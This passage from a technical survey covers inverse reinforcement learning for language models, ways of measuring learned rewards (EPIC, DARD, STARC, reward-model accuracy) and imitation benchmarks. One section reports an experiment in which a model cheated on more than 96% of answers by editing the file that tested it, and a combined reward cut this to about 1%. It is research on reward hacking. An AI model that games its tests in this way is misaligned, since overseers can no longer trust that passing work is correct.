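Language-model researchers have recently compared IRL with cloning on demonstrations. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes two precursors from 2024. Wulfmeier and colleagues studied scalable IRL as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to distinguish a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, then used it to pick the best of several answers. They kept the classifier fixed and left repeated adversarial training for later work.

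Wiliński and colleagues' own method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter language model. A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. As the policy changes, PARED refits the classifier to the policy's recent answers.

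The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the same questions differently for adults and for children. Another language model then compared its answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience, in both orders. These are the win rates, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Cloning, then the inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
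| Cloning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | – |
| Cloning, then the raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | – |
| Inferred reward from the start | 72.1% | 64.6% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, training on the inferred reward improved a cloned model but was a poor substitute for cloning. With 500, it scored higher than cloning, whichever starting point was used. Its lead over direct preference optimisation is less certain, since the 95% intervals overlap (83.0–88.2% against 78.9–84.7%).

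Maximising the larger model's scores made the cloned model worse, dropping it to 73.8%, while learning from the demonstrations how to weigh those scores made it better. Cloning never had access to the scores, though, so PARED's advantage over cloning doesn't come from the demonstrations alone.

The results were weaker on Gemma, a model family from Google. Cloning won 50.1% of the time, using the inferred reward after cloning won 61.8%, and using it from the start won 51.7%. The gain after cloning came mainly from answers for children. Here the raw scores did much better than the inferred reward, at 75.9%, so learning the weights from demonstrations is not reliably worth the effort.

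Refitting the reward was essential when length was one of the features. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens (word fragments), and the first classifier had learned to favour longer answers. When Wiliński and colleagues froze that classifier and used it to train the cloned model, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate was only 58.1%. By then, the model's answer received a higher reward than the demonstration in more than 90% of pairs. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens.

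Removing length from the features worked about as well, with the frozen reward reaching 83.7% after cloning. When training started from the original model, the refitted reward without the length feature reached 84.6%, compared with 79.0% for cloning. The inferred reward's worse result than cloning in the table therefore depended on the choice of features.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people. The experiment shows that a small model can get closer to a larger one this way. People's answers vary more and contain different mistakes. The judge was also a single language model, which may give higher scores to answers written in the style of other language models.

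### Learning to reason without an answer key

Demonstrations often contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it, so cloning has no reasoning to copy. A reward for good answers can still train the reasoning, because the model generates different lines of reasoning and training reinforces those that lead to higher rewards.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, did this with a method called RARO, which uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic is given that answer and the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or calls a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get a partial reward for a tie.

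Cai and colleagues compared RARO with cloning and, where an automatic check existed, with training on a verifiable reward:

| Task | Model size | Cloning | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| General mathematics | 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| General mathematics | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
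| Poetry: win rate against the expert's poem | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beat behavioural cloning in every comparison, but on mathematics it remained well behind training with a verifiable reward. Poetry has no answer key, so GPT-5 judged the poems.

Reasoning explains much of the gain. On the number puzzle, RARO scored 61.3% with a limit of 4,096 tokens but only 33.1% with 256, while cloning scored 40.7% whatever the limit. The RARO model had learned to try a combination and backtrack when the total was too high, so language models can recover from mistakes if they have enough tokens to reason before answering. Another method had the original model add reasoning to the demonstrations, then cloned them. It scored only 12.5% on the puzzle but 48.6% on mathematics with the largest model.

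The method is also sensitive to how the critic is set up. With the smallest model on mathematics, removing the critic's reasoning reduced the score from 41.3% to 35.9%, almost exactly what cloning achieved. Showing the critic one answer at a time instead of a pair reduced it to 36.9%.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that did include reasoning. Their version of AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish good reasoning from bad, and scores the reasoning at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. They tried it with three models on three sets of questions and report that it beat cloning in seven of the nine cases, taking the best kind of scoring each time. Scoring only at the end would also have won seven. But the averages over the three models look less impressive:

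| Questions | Cloning | Inferred reward, scored at the end | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 71.1% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 49.7% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Medicine | 70.8% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement was in arithmetic. The verifiable reward did best in all nine cases. Scoring every token was unstable, and in one arithmetic run accuracy fell to 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for cloning.

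The arithmetic result also relies on checking the model's answers against the expert's. The classifier's good examples include the model's own reasoning whenever its final answer matches the expert's, and its bad examples include reasoning that led to a different answer. Without this matching, a smaller model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 56% to 31%. Fanconi and colleagues correctly describe their method as using only demonstrations, but each demonstration supplied a correct answer to check against, so part of the gain over cloning comes from having a verifiable reward.

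### Combining a check with demonstrations

When an automatic check is available, demonstrations can supply what it leaves out. A unit test can establish that a program works, but not that a colleague would want to read it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

$$\text{reward} = \text{pass} \times D$$

where "pass" is 1 or 0 and $D$ is a discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A working repair that looks like a person's might earn 0.6, and a working repair that looks nothing like one might earn 0.1. A broken repair earns nothing, however natural it looks.

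On a set of human-written bug fixes, this raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone was about as accurate, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Cloning produced small, natural edits that often failed to fix the bug.

The experiment also included training with the discriminator but without the tests, which is the closest of its methods to plain IRL. The resulting model matched the size of people's edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. RARO's critic, by contrast, could reason about a pair of answers. Correctness is harder to recognise from examples than the shortness of an edit, so an inferred reward improves correctness only if the critic can judge it.

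For stories, a language model scored quality by comparing each story with a human one. Training on that score alone gave the highest win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The combined reward raised the win rate from 2% to 22% and kept the stories much more varied. Cloning lowered the win rate because the stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to compounding error.

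Their last test used a deliberately faulty check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle, but it could also pass by editing the file that tested its answer. With the check alone as the reward, the model cheated on more than 96% of its answers, even with a penalty for moving away from the cloned model. With the combined reward, it cheated on about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

The discriminator worked here because cheating came to distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Suppose the policy cheats in 96% of its passing answers. An ideal discriminator that looks only at cheating then gives a cheating answer a $0.10/(0.10+0.96)$, or 9%, probability of being a demonstration, and an honest answer a $0.90/(0.90+0.04)$, or 96%, probability. Honest answers therefore receive about ten times as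 much reward. If most of the demonstrations had involved cheating, the same mechanism would have encouraged it.

### Where the reward is worth learning

The evidence favours cloning first and then training on an inferred reward, at least when the demonstrations are few or leave out the reasoning, and when good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. Where a reliable check exists, training on it has beaten training on an inferred reward in every direct comparison here. Cloning alone remains hard to beat when demonstrations are plentiful and a new answer can closely follow the old ones. It also takes much less compute than the adversarial methods, which have to generate fresh answers and keep retraining a critic.

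These language models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. A larger model might copy so well that the reward adds less, or it might be a better critic, as RARO's mathematics results suggest, since the gains there grew with model size. The experiments measured whether the answers improved, but did not test whether the inferred reward matched what the demonstrators wanted.

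The main omission is a test in a changed environment, where a reward has its clearest theoretical advantage over a copied policy. Fanconi and colleagues came closest, using rewards learned on one set of questions to choose among 16 answers to questions from another. This improved accuracy over choosing at random in every combination, by up to 13 percentage points. But choosing among finished answers is an easier test than training a new policy, which could learn to exploit the reward's mistakes.

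## Measuring how good a reward is

To test whether a learned reward matches what the demonstrators wanted, a researcher needs to measure how far apart two reward functions are. The obvious method is to subtract one from the other, but this can give the wrong answer. Take the fork with the hill, where the true weights are 0.25 per minute and 2 per hill:

| Reward function | Route A | Route B | Average difference from the truth | Route it favours |
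|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.5 | −3.5 | 0 | B |
| Ten times the true reward | −45 | −35 | 36 | B |
| Slightly wrong reward | −3.9 | −4.1 | 0.6 | A |

The second reward is off by 36 points on average but still leads to the right route, while the third is off by only 0.6 points and leads to the wrong one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this can happen with any reward. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number moves its values far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks behaviours. A tiny negative multiple reverses the ranking, yet its values can be very close to those of an equally tiny positive multiple, which preserves it.

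### Training a policy and scoring it

The most common test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return or regret under the true reward. IRL papers often report the *expected value difference*, which is essentially the regret. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that is best for the learned reward, with both values measured under the true reward and averaged over starting states.

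These scores measure how well the machine behaves, which is what most users care about, but they depend on the optimiser as well as the reward. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal without hitting a set of bouncing balls. Agents trained on the true reward averaged a return of 9.6, while those trained on the same reward with potential shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, averaged 12.0. The shaped reward looks 25% better than the true reward on this test, though it only made learning easier. Similarly, a good reward will look bad if training fails.

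A bad reward can also look good if it leads to the right first choice but ranks the other options wrongly, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes. Suppose the city again has Route C, the flat road that takes 20 minutes, and a program has learned a hill weight of 5 instead of 2. The program still takes Route B, so its regret is zero. If roadworks close B, it takes C, although A is better by half a point. Tests with B open could not have revealed this error, because the program never had to choose between A and C.

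Testing in a changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did with the disabled ant, catches some of these errors. But each change needs another training run, and the test covers only the changes the researcher thought of. In driving or medicine, running an untested policy may also be too dangerous.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that needs no training run, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two steps.

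**Remove the shaping.** Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a move from state $s$ when the action and the next state are both random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random starting states. Replace each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

If someone has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the last three terms change by exactly the opposite amount, so the shaping cancels.

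**Take the Pearson distance.** Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This measure is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall together and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change it.

Suppose a van carries goods from a depot to a shop, and at each step it can stay where it is or drive to the other place. The true reward is 4 for each drive from depot to shop. One learned reward pays the van when it leaves the shop, and a bit for waiting there. Another pays it whenever it ends a step at the shop. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and all four moves equally likely, the first step changes the rewards as follows:

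| Move | True reward | Pays for leaving the shop | Pays for being at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 → −1.5 | 0 → −1.5 | 0 → −2 |
| Depot to shop | 4 → 1.5 | 0 → 1.5 | 4 → 2 |
| Shop to depot | 0 → 0.5 | 8 → 0.5 | 0 → −2 |
| Shop to shop | 0 → −0.5 | 4 → −0.5 | 4 → 2 |

For example, the true reward averages 0 for moves from the shop, 2 for moves from the depot and 1 overall. The adjusted reward for driving from depot to shop is therefore $4 + 0.5\times 0 - 2 - 0.5\times 1 = 1.5$.

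The first learned reward is the true reward with shaping added, so its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0. The second has a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward, which gives a distance of 0.53. A van trained on the second reward drives to the shop and parks there. Without the first step, the distances would have been 0.87 for the first reward and 0.46 for the second, making the harmless reward look much worse than the harmful one.

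Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the regret of using $\pi_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $K$ is large if either policy often makes moves that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any transition dynamics but can be very loose. For the parked van, the bound is more than 100 points, while the actual regret, starting from the depot, is 1.33.

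In practice the distance was more useful than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards in a simulated maze and trained new policies on each, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved:

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the truth | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
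| Comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

A distance measured in the original maze showed which of the four learned rewards were good and which were bad in both mazes. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so a test that used those policies would have passed both rewards.

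The last row shows how EPIC can fail. Gleave and colleagues built "Mirage" by adding a false goal, worth more than the real one, in a part of the maze that a randomly moving agent rarely reaches. They took the coverage distribution from such an agent, so the false goal hardly affected the distance. The distance rose to 0.40 when they mixed in moves from an expert that got round the wall more often. The correlation can reveal an error only in moves that the coverage distribution includes.

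### DARD

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other, including pairs that no action connects. A home robot can't jump across a room in one step, so a reward network has never trained on such a jump and may output anything for it. Wulfe and colleagues' *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) changes the first step to

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, n(s,s')$$

where $m(s)$ now averages only over moves that the agent could make from $s$. The last term, $n(s,s')$, is the average reward for moving from a state one step after $s$ to a state one step after $s'$. The second step is the same as EPIC's.

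In the bouncing-balls task, a network trained to reproduce the shaped true reward produced agents as good as those trained on that reward itself. The network's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. Wulfe and colleagues had chosen the network's inputs to provoke this problem, so the gap between the two measures may be smaller elsewhere. On a robot-arm task, a reward learned from comparisons produced much worse agents than one learned from reward labels (returns of 33 and 82), but its EPIC distance was slightly smaller. Its DARD distance was slightly larger, as it should be (0.064 compared with 0.050).

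DARD needs a model of the transition dynamics and assumes that they stay roughly the same. It is also unreliable when all the moves from a state earn nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot that acts many times a second, because small errors in the network then dominate the comparison. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another variant for data that contain few of the possible moves and proves a regret bound for it.

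### STARC and the dispute over regret

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound measures regret against the wrong yardstick. (Gleave, EPIC's lead author, is also an author of the STARC paper.) Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$, and suppose that the learned reward $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. The two kinds of bound on the loss from switching to $\pi_2$ are

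$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

with a different constant $U$ in each. The first compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward function. The second compares it with the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve.

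The difference matters when a reward gives many points for something the agent can never do. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 points for an impossible jump from home straight to the beach. For possible trips, the first gives 1 more point for the left road, and the second gives 1 more for the right. The EPIC distance is small because both rewards give the same 1,000 points for the jump. An agent trained on the second reward loses 1 point as measured by the first, which is tiny compared with 1,000, so EPIC's bound holds. By the second standard, the regret is the largest possible because the agent could not have lost more than 1 point.

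Skalse and colleagues proved that, on their definition, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. It gives no lower bound because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank every policy the same way. In the example of the café and the garage, at 50:50 odds, rewards of 4 and 2 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 6 and 0, but EPIC treats them as different because it removes only potential shaping.

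STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes both kinds of difference:

1. Replace the reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards related by shaping or S′-redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a) = E_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

2. Divide the result by its own size, so that scale doesn't matter.
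3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the van, a random policy gives exactly the adjusted rewards in the table above, because a van that moves at random is equally likely to end up in either place. The distance that Skalse and Abate used to study wrong behavioural models also belongs to this family.

Every STARC distance satisfies the second inequality. Worst-case regret is also at least some positive constant times the distance, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues' original bound covered only optimal policies, but this result covers any pair of policies, which is useful because training seldom finds an optimal one.

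Both sets of theorems are correct, and they suit different uses. STARC depends on the transition dynamics, so its result applies to one environment, and a researcher has to compute it again for another. EPIC's designers wanted a single number for a reward that might be used in any environment, which is a reason to count transitions that are impossible in the current one. They also accepted that no distance of that kind can bound regret from below, because in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, every policy does equally well, however wrong the reward is.

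Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. How size and distance are measured can matter more than which method is used, since one poor combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's adjusted rewards to 0.052.

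In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimates were much rougher. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but its estimated distance was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. Sampling noise can only increase the estimated distance. The five rewards were still in the right order, so the estimates could be used to rank rewards but not to show that any of them was close to the true reward.

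All three distances require the true reward, which researchers usually have only in a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest obtaining a good stand-in once and comparing learned rewards with it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, if the stand-in is 0.05 from the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a simpler comparison, checking how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. This avoids training a policy, but the set has to be large and varied.

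### Agreement with people's choices

For language models, the usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of cases in which the reward model gives the highest score to the answer that people preferred. Measuring it requires only labelled answers, not knowledge of the true reward.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other subjects. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. People wrote most of the prompts, but the labels come from automatic checks, language model judges and manual review.

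Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the correlation between the models' scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87. The scores were less predictive for reinforcement learning. When the same policy was trained with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, and some of the highest scorers hardly helped because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

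*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports a closer link with both uses than other benchmarks have.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a starker case. They compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
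| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Policy trained on it | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The learned reward rose steadily in both training runs. Lai and colleagues blame the features that a reward model bases its scores on. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly gives a higher score to a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but it does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that reward can learn to write bullet points without learning to write sympathetic replies.

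A score that counted only choices with sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. These results come from only a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give sound reasons. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged how well the models' reasons matched them.

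### Why accuracy is not enough for training

Accuracy counts only the order of the rewards. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the reward is 0.25 under the second and 10,000 times smaller under the first. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as

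$$\left(\text{reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so the minimum training time is about 22 times higher with the first reward model. For best-of-n, which needs only the order, they proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts one use better than the other.

They also tested the idea by putting several reward models on the same scale and training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each. One model ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar rewards. It improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because they deliberately included the model that ranked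 every pair correctly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, when the policy has time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another, which a single leaderboard can't reflect.

Some errors in a reward even help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that often gives a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and rarely gives the best one, worth 1. Training on these true rewards can leave the policy stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. Training on a false reward of −1 for the mediocre answer moves the policy straight to the best one.

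Shang and colleagues therefore changed the accuracy score so that wrong rankings don't count when the bad answers all get less than the policy's average reward, since training won't push the policy towards them. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, the new score usually predicted the outcome of training better than plain accuracy did. Its correlation with the outcome was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

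### Low average error and high regret

Even a very small error on the training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose 999 of 1,000 recorded trips go by road and one takes a 6-minute short cut along a footpath full of pedestrians. The true reward for the footpath trip is −100, but a reward model gives it −1.5 because it counts only the minutes. The model is exactly right about the road trips, so its average error is less than 0.1 points per trip. An agent that maximises this reward drives down the footpath every time, with a regret of 96.5 points per trip.

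*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies this mismatch in general. The average error is measured on the trips in the data, but optimisation changes which trips occur and makes those that the model overrates more common. This also causes the over-optimisation curve for language models, and probably the weak correlation that Metz and colleagues found.

In this example, an average error below 0.0965 points would rule out the footpath. If the footpath appeared in one trip in a million instead of one in a thousand, the limit would be a thousand times lower. The tolerable error therefore depends on how rare the worst mistakes are in the data, which the average error doesn't show.

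### What each measure needs

| Measure | True reward | Transition dynamics | Human judges | Training run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, regret, expected value difference | Yes | An environment to run in | No | Yes | Wrong preferences among options the policy never needs |
| The same scores in a changed environment | Yes | A second environment | No | Usually another | Changes nobody tested |
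| EPIC | Yes | No | No | No | Errors on moves missing from the coverage distribution |
| DARD | Yes | A model of them | No | No | Errors that matter only under new dynamics |
| STARC | Yes | Samples from the environment | No | No, but it needs value estimates for one fixed policy | Errors that matter only under new dynamics |
| Accuracy, as in RewardBench 2 | No | No | Yes, or a substitute | No | Rewards too close together, and right choices for wrong reasons |
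| Accuracy with sound reasons, as in R-Align | No | No | Yes, plus reference reasons | No | Errors on answers outside the test |
| Reward variance | No | Samples from the policy | No | No | Whether the reward favours the right answers |

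## Baselines and test design for a fair comparison

Even with a good measure, scores from different papers are hard to compare. On a simulated four-legged ant, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports 739 for GAIL and 646 for AIRL, so the two look about equal. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a library of reward-learning code, reports 2,126 for GAIL and −110 for AIRL, with the expert scoring 2,408 and a random agent −356. Fu and colleagues got good results with AIRL, but they used their own version of the ant, which may explain part of the gap.

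The environment isn't the only thing that varies:

- **Inputs.** Several teams reported solving a Minecraft task about mining a diamond. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, point out that these successes often relied on giving the agent the full game state instead of the screen image, or on simplifying the environment.
- **Tuning.** *MLREF* (2026), a method in which a language model writes the reward, uses the reward from the best of three complete runs. If runs differ only by chance, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a rival needs three runs too.
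- **Access to the answer.** According to *PROF* (2025), methods that write rewards as code generally choose among candidates by their success rate in the environment. IRL methods don't usually have that score.
- **Demonstrators.** Many IRL papers use demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) is a recent example.

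### Demonstrations from people

A trained agent can supply any number of demonstrations, and the experimenter knows its reward. But methods that work well on its demonstrations may not be the ones that work well on people's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to test over 50 design choices in methods like GAIL and AIRL. On two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had demonstrations from both sources. Some of the best choices depended on the source:

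| Design choice | Trained agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward to compute from the discriminator | $\log D - \log(1-D)$, as in AIRL | $-\log(1-D)$, as in GAIL |
| Showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states | Usually helps | Hurts |
| Techniques that stop the discriminator overfitting | Help less | Help more |

AIRL's and GAIL's rewards differ mainly in how they treat behaviour that the expert never shows. If $D = 0.001$, AIRL's reward is −6.9 and GAIL's is 0.001. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought the job was done, but the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it couldn't match them perfectly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a method with a limited penalty for each mismatch copes better with this. They also warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

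People's demonstrations can be easier to learn from than an automated controller's. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) fine-tuned a robot-control model on successful demonstrations from a controller and, separately, on the same number from people. The model succeeded on 56.7% of attempts after training on the controller's demonstrations and 97.7% after training on the people's.

### Implementation details

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small tasks that each test for one fault. In one pair of tasks, the agent gets the same reward at every step and can end the episode early. It should stay if the reward is +1 and leave if the reward is −1. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. A third implementation had the opposite pattern.

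The sign of the learned reward can bias an agent towards prolonging or ending an episode, whatever the demonstrations show. Because $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, the agent can collect more of it by prolonging the episode. $\log D$ is always negative, so the agent does better by ending the episode early. Many benchmarks end the episode when a walking robot falls over, so a bias towards long episodes can be mistaken for skill. Orsini and colleagues found that $-\log(1-D)$ had a large advantage on such tasks, but it disappeared when they corrected how training handled the end of an episode.

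Other implementation details matter as much. On a curve-following task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random. Orsini and colleagues also found that rescaling the agent's inputs often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. Two methods being compared therefore need to share code wherever they don't have to differ.

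### The test suites

DERAIL also has tasks that favour either demonstrations or comparisons. In one, the expert starts at a fork and always takes the branch with the best ending, while the learner starts on the other branch, which has two endings. The demonstrations don't show which of those two is better, but comparisons can. Another task favours demonstrations, because only one sequence of ten two-way choices earns any reward. An agent choosing at random finds it once in 1,024 attempts on average, and until it does, the judges have no successful attempt to prefer. All the demonstrators and judges in DERAIL are simulated.

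Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, used human demonstrations and tested what happens when the setting changes. People showed a robot how to push blocks around in one fixed layout, ten times per task. The tests then changed the layout, colours, shapes, number of blocks or dynamics, usually one at a time. Average scores, out of 1, fell sharply when the layout changed:

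| | Original setting | Random layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

These scores are for policies transferred unchanged. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, an early form of IRL, but couldn't get it to work well on most tasks. The MAGICAL results therefore don't yet show whether retraining on an inferred reward would help.

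BASALT, a competition that ran in 2021 and 2022, used Minecraft tasks with no reward function, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) allowed any kind of human input, as long as contractors who knew Minecraft could provide it after at most 30 minutes of extra instruction. Human judges watched pairs of videos and picked the agent that did better.

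The results don't consistently favour one kind of input. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that an IRL method trained only on demonstrations came second in 2021, scoring 0.61 against 0.67 for the winner and −0.21 for cloning. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 winner, which combined hand-written scripts with learned components, scored 0.73. Two teams whose methods learned rewards from comparisons scored −0.36 and −0.38, just below cloning at −0.32. The two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43.

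BASALT came closer than most tests to limiting human time, because the organisers allowed ten hours of human feedback when they retrained the leading entries. But the limit didn't cover work done beforehand. The 2021 winner relied on about 82,000 images labelled by people, and labelling that many would take 46 hours at two seconds each.

The "imitation" library implements seven algorithms behind one interface, including behavioral cloning, GAIL, AIRL and learning from comparisons. Metz and colleagues' library works with it, simulates six kinds of input, and includes behavioral cloning as a baseline.

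| Suite | What it isolates | Source of the human input | What a full comparison would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERAIL | Single faults and abilities | Simulated | Real people and written rewards |
| MAGICAL | Changes of setting | People | Comparisons and written rewards |
| BASALT | Tasks with no reward function | People | Equal effort and a known true reward |
| "imitation" | The algorithm, with shared code | Trained agents, in its own benchmarks | Real people and written rewards |
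| Metz and colleagues' library | The kind of input | Simulated | Real people and written rewards |

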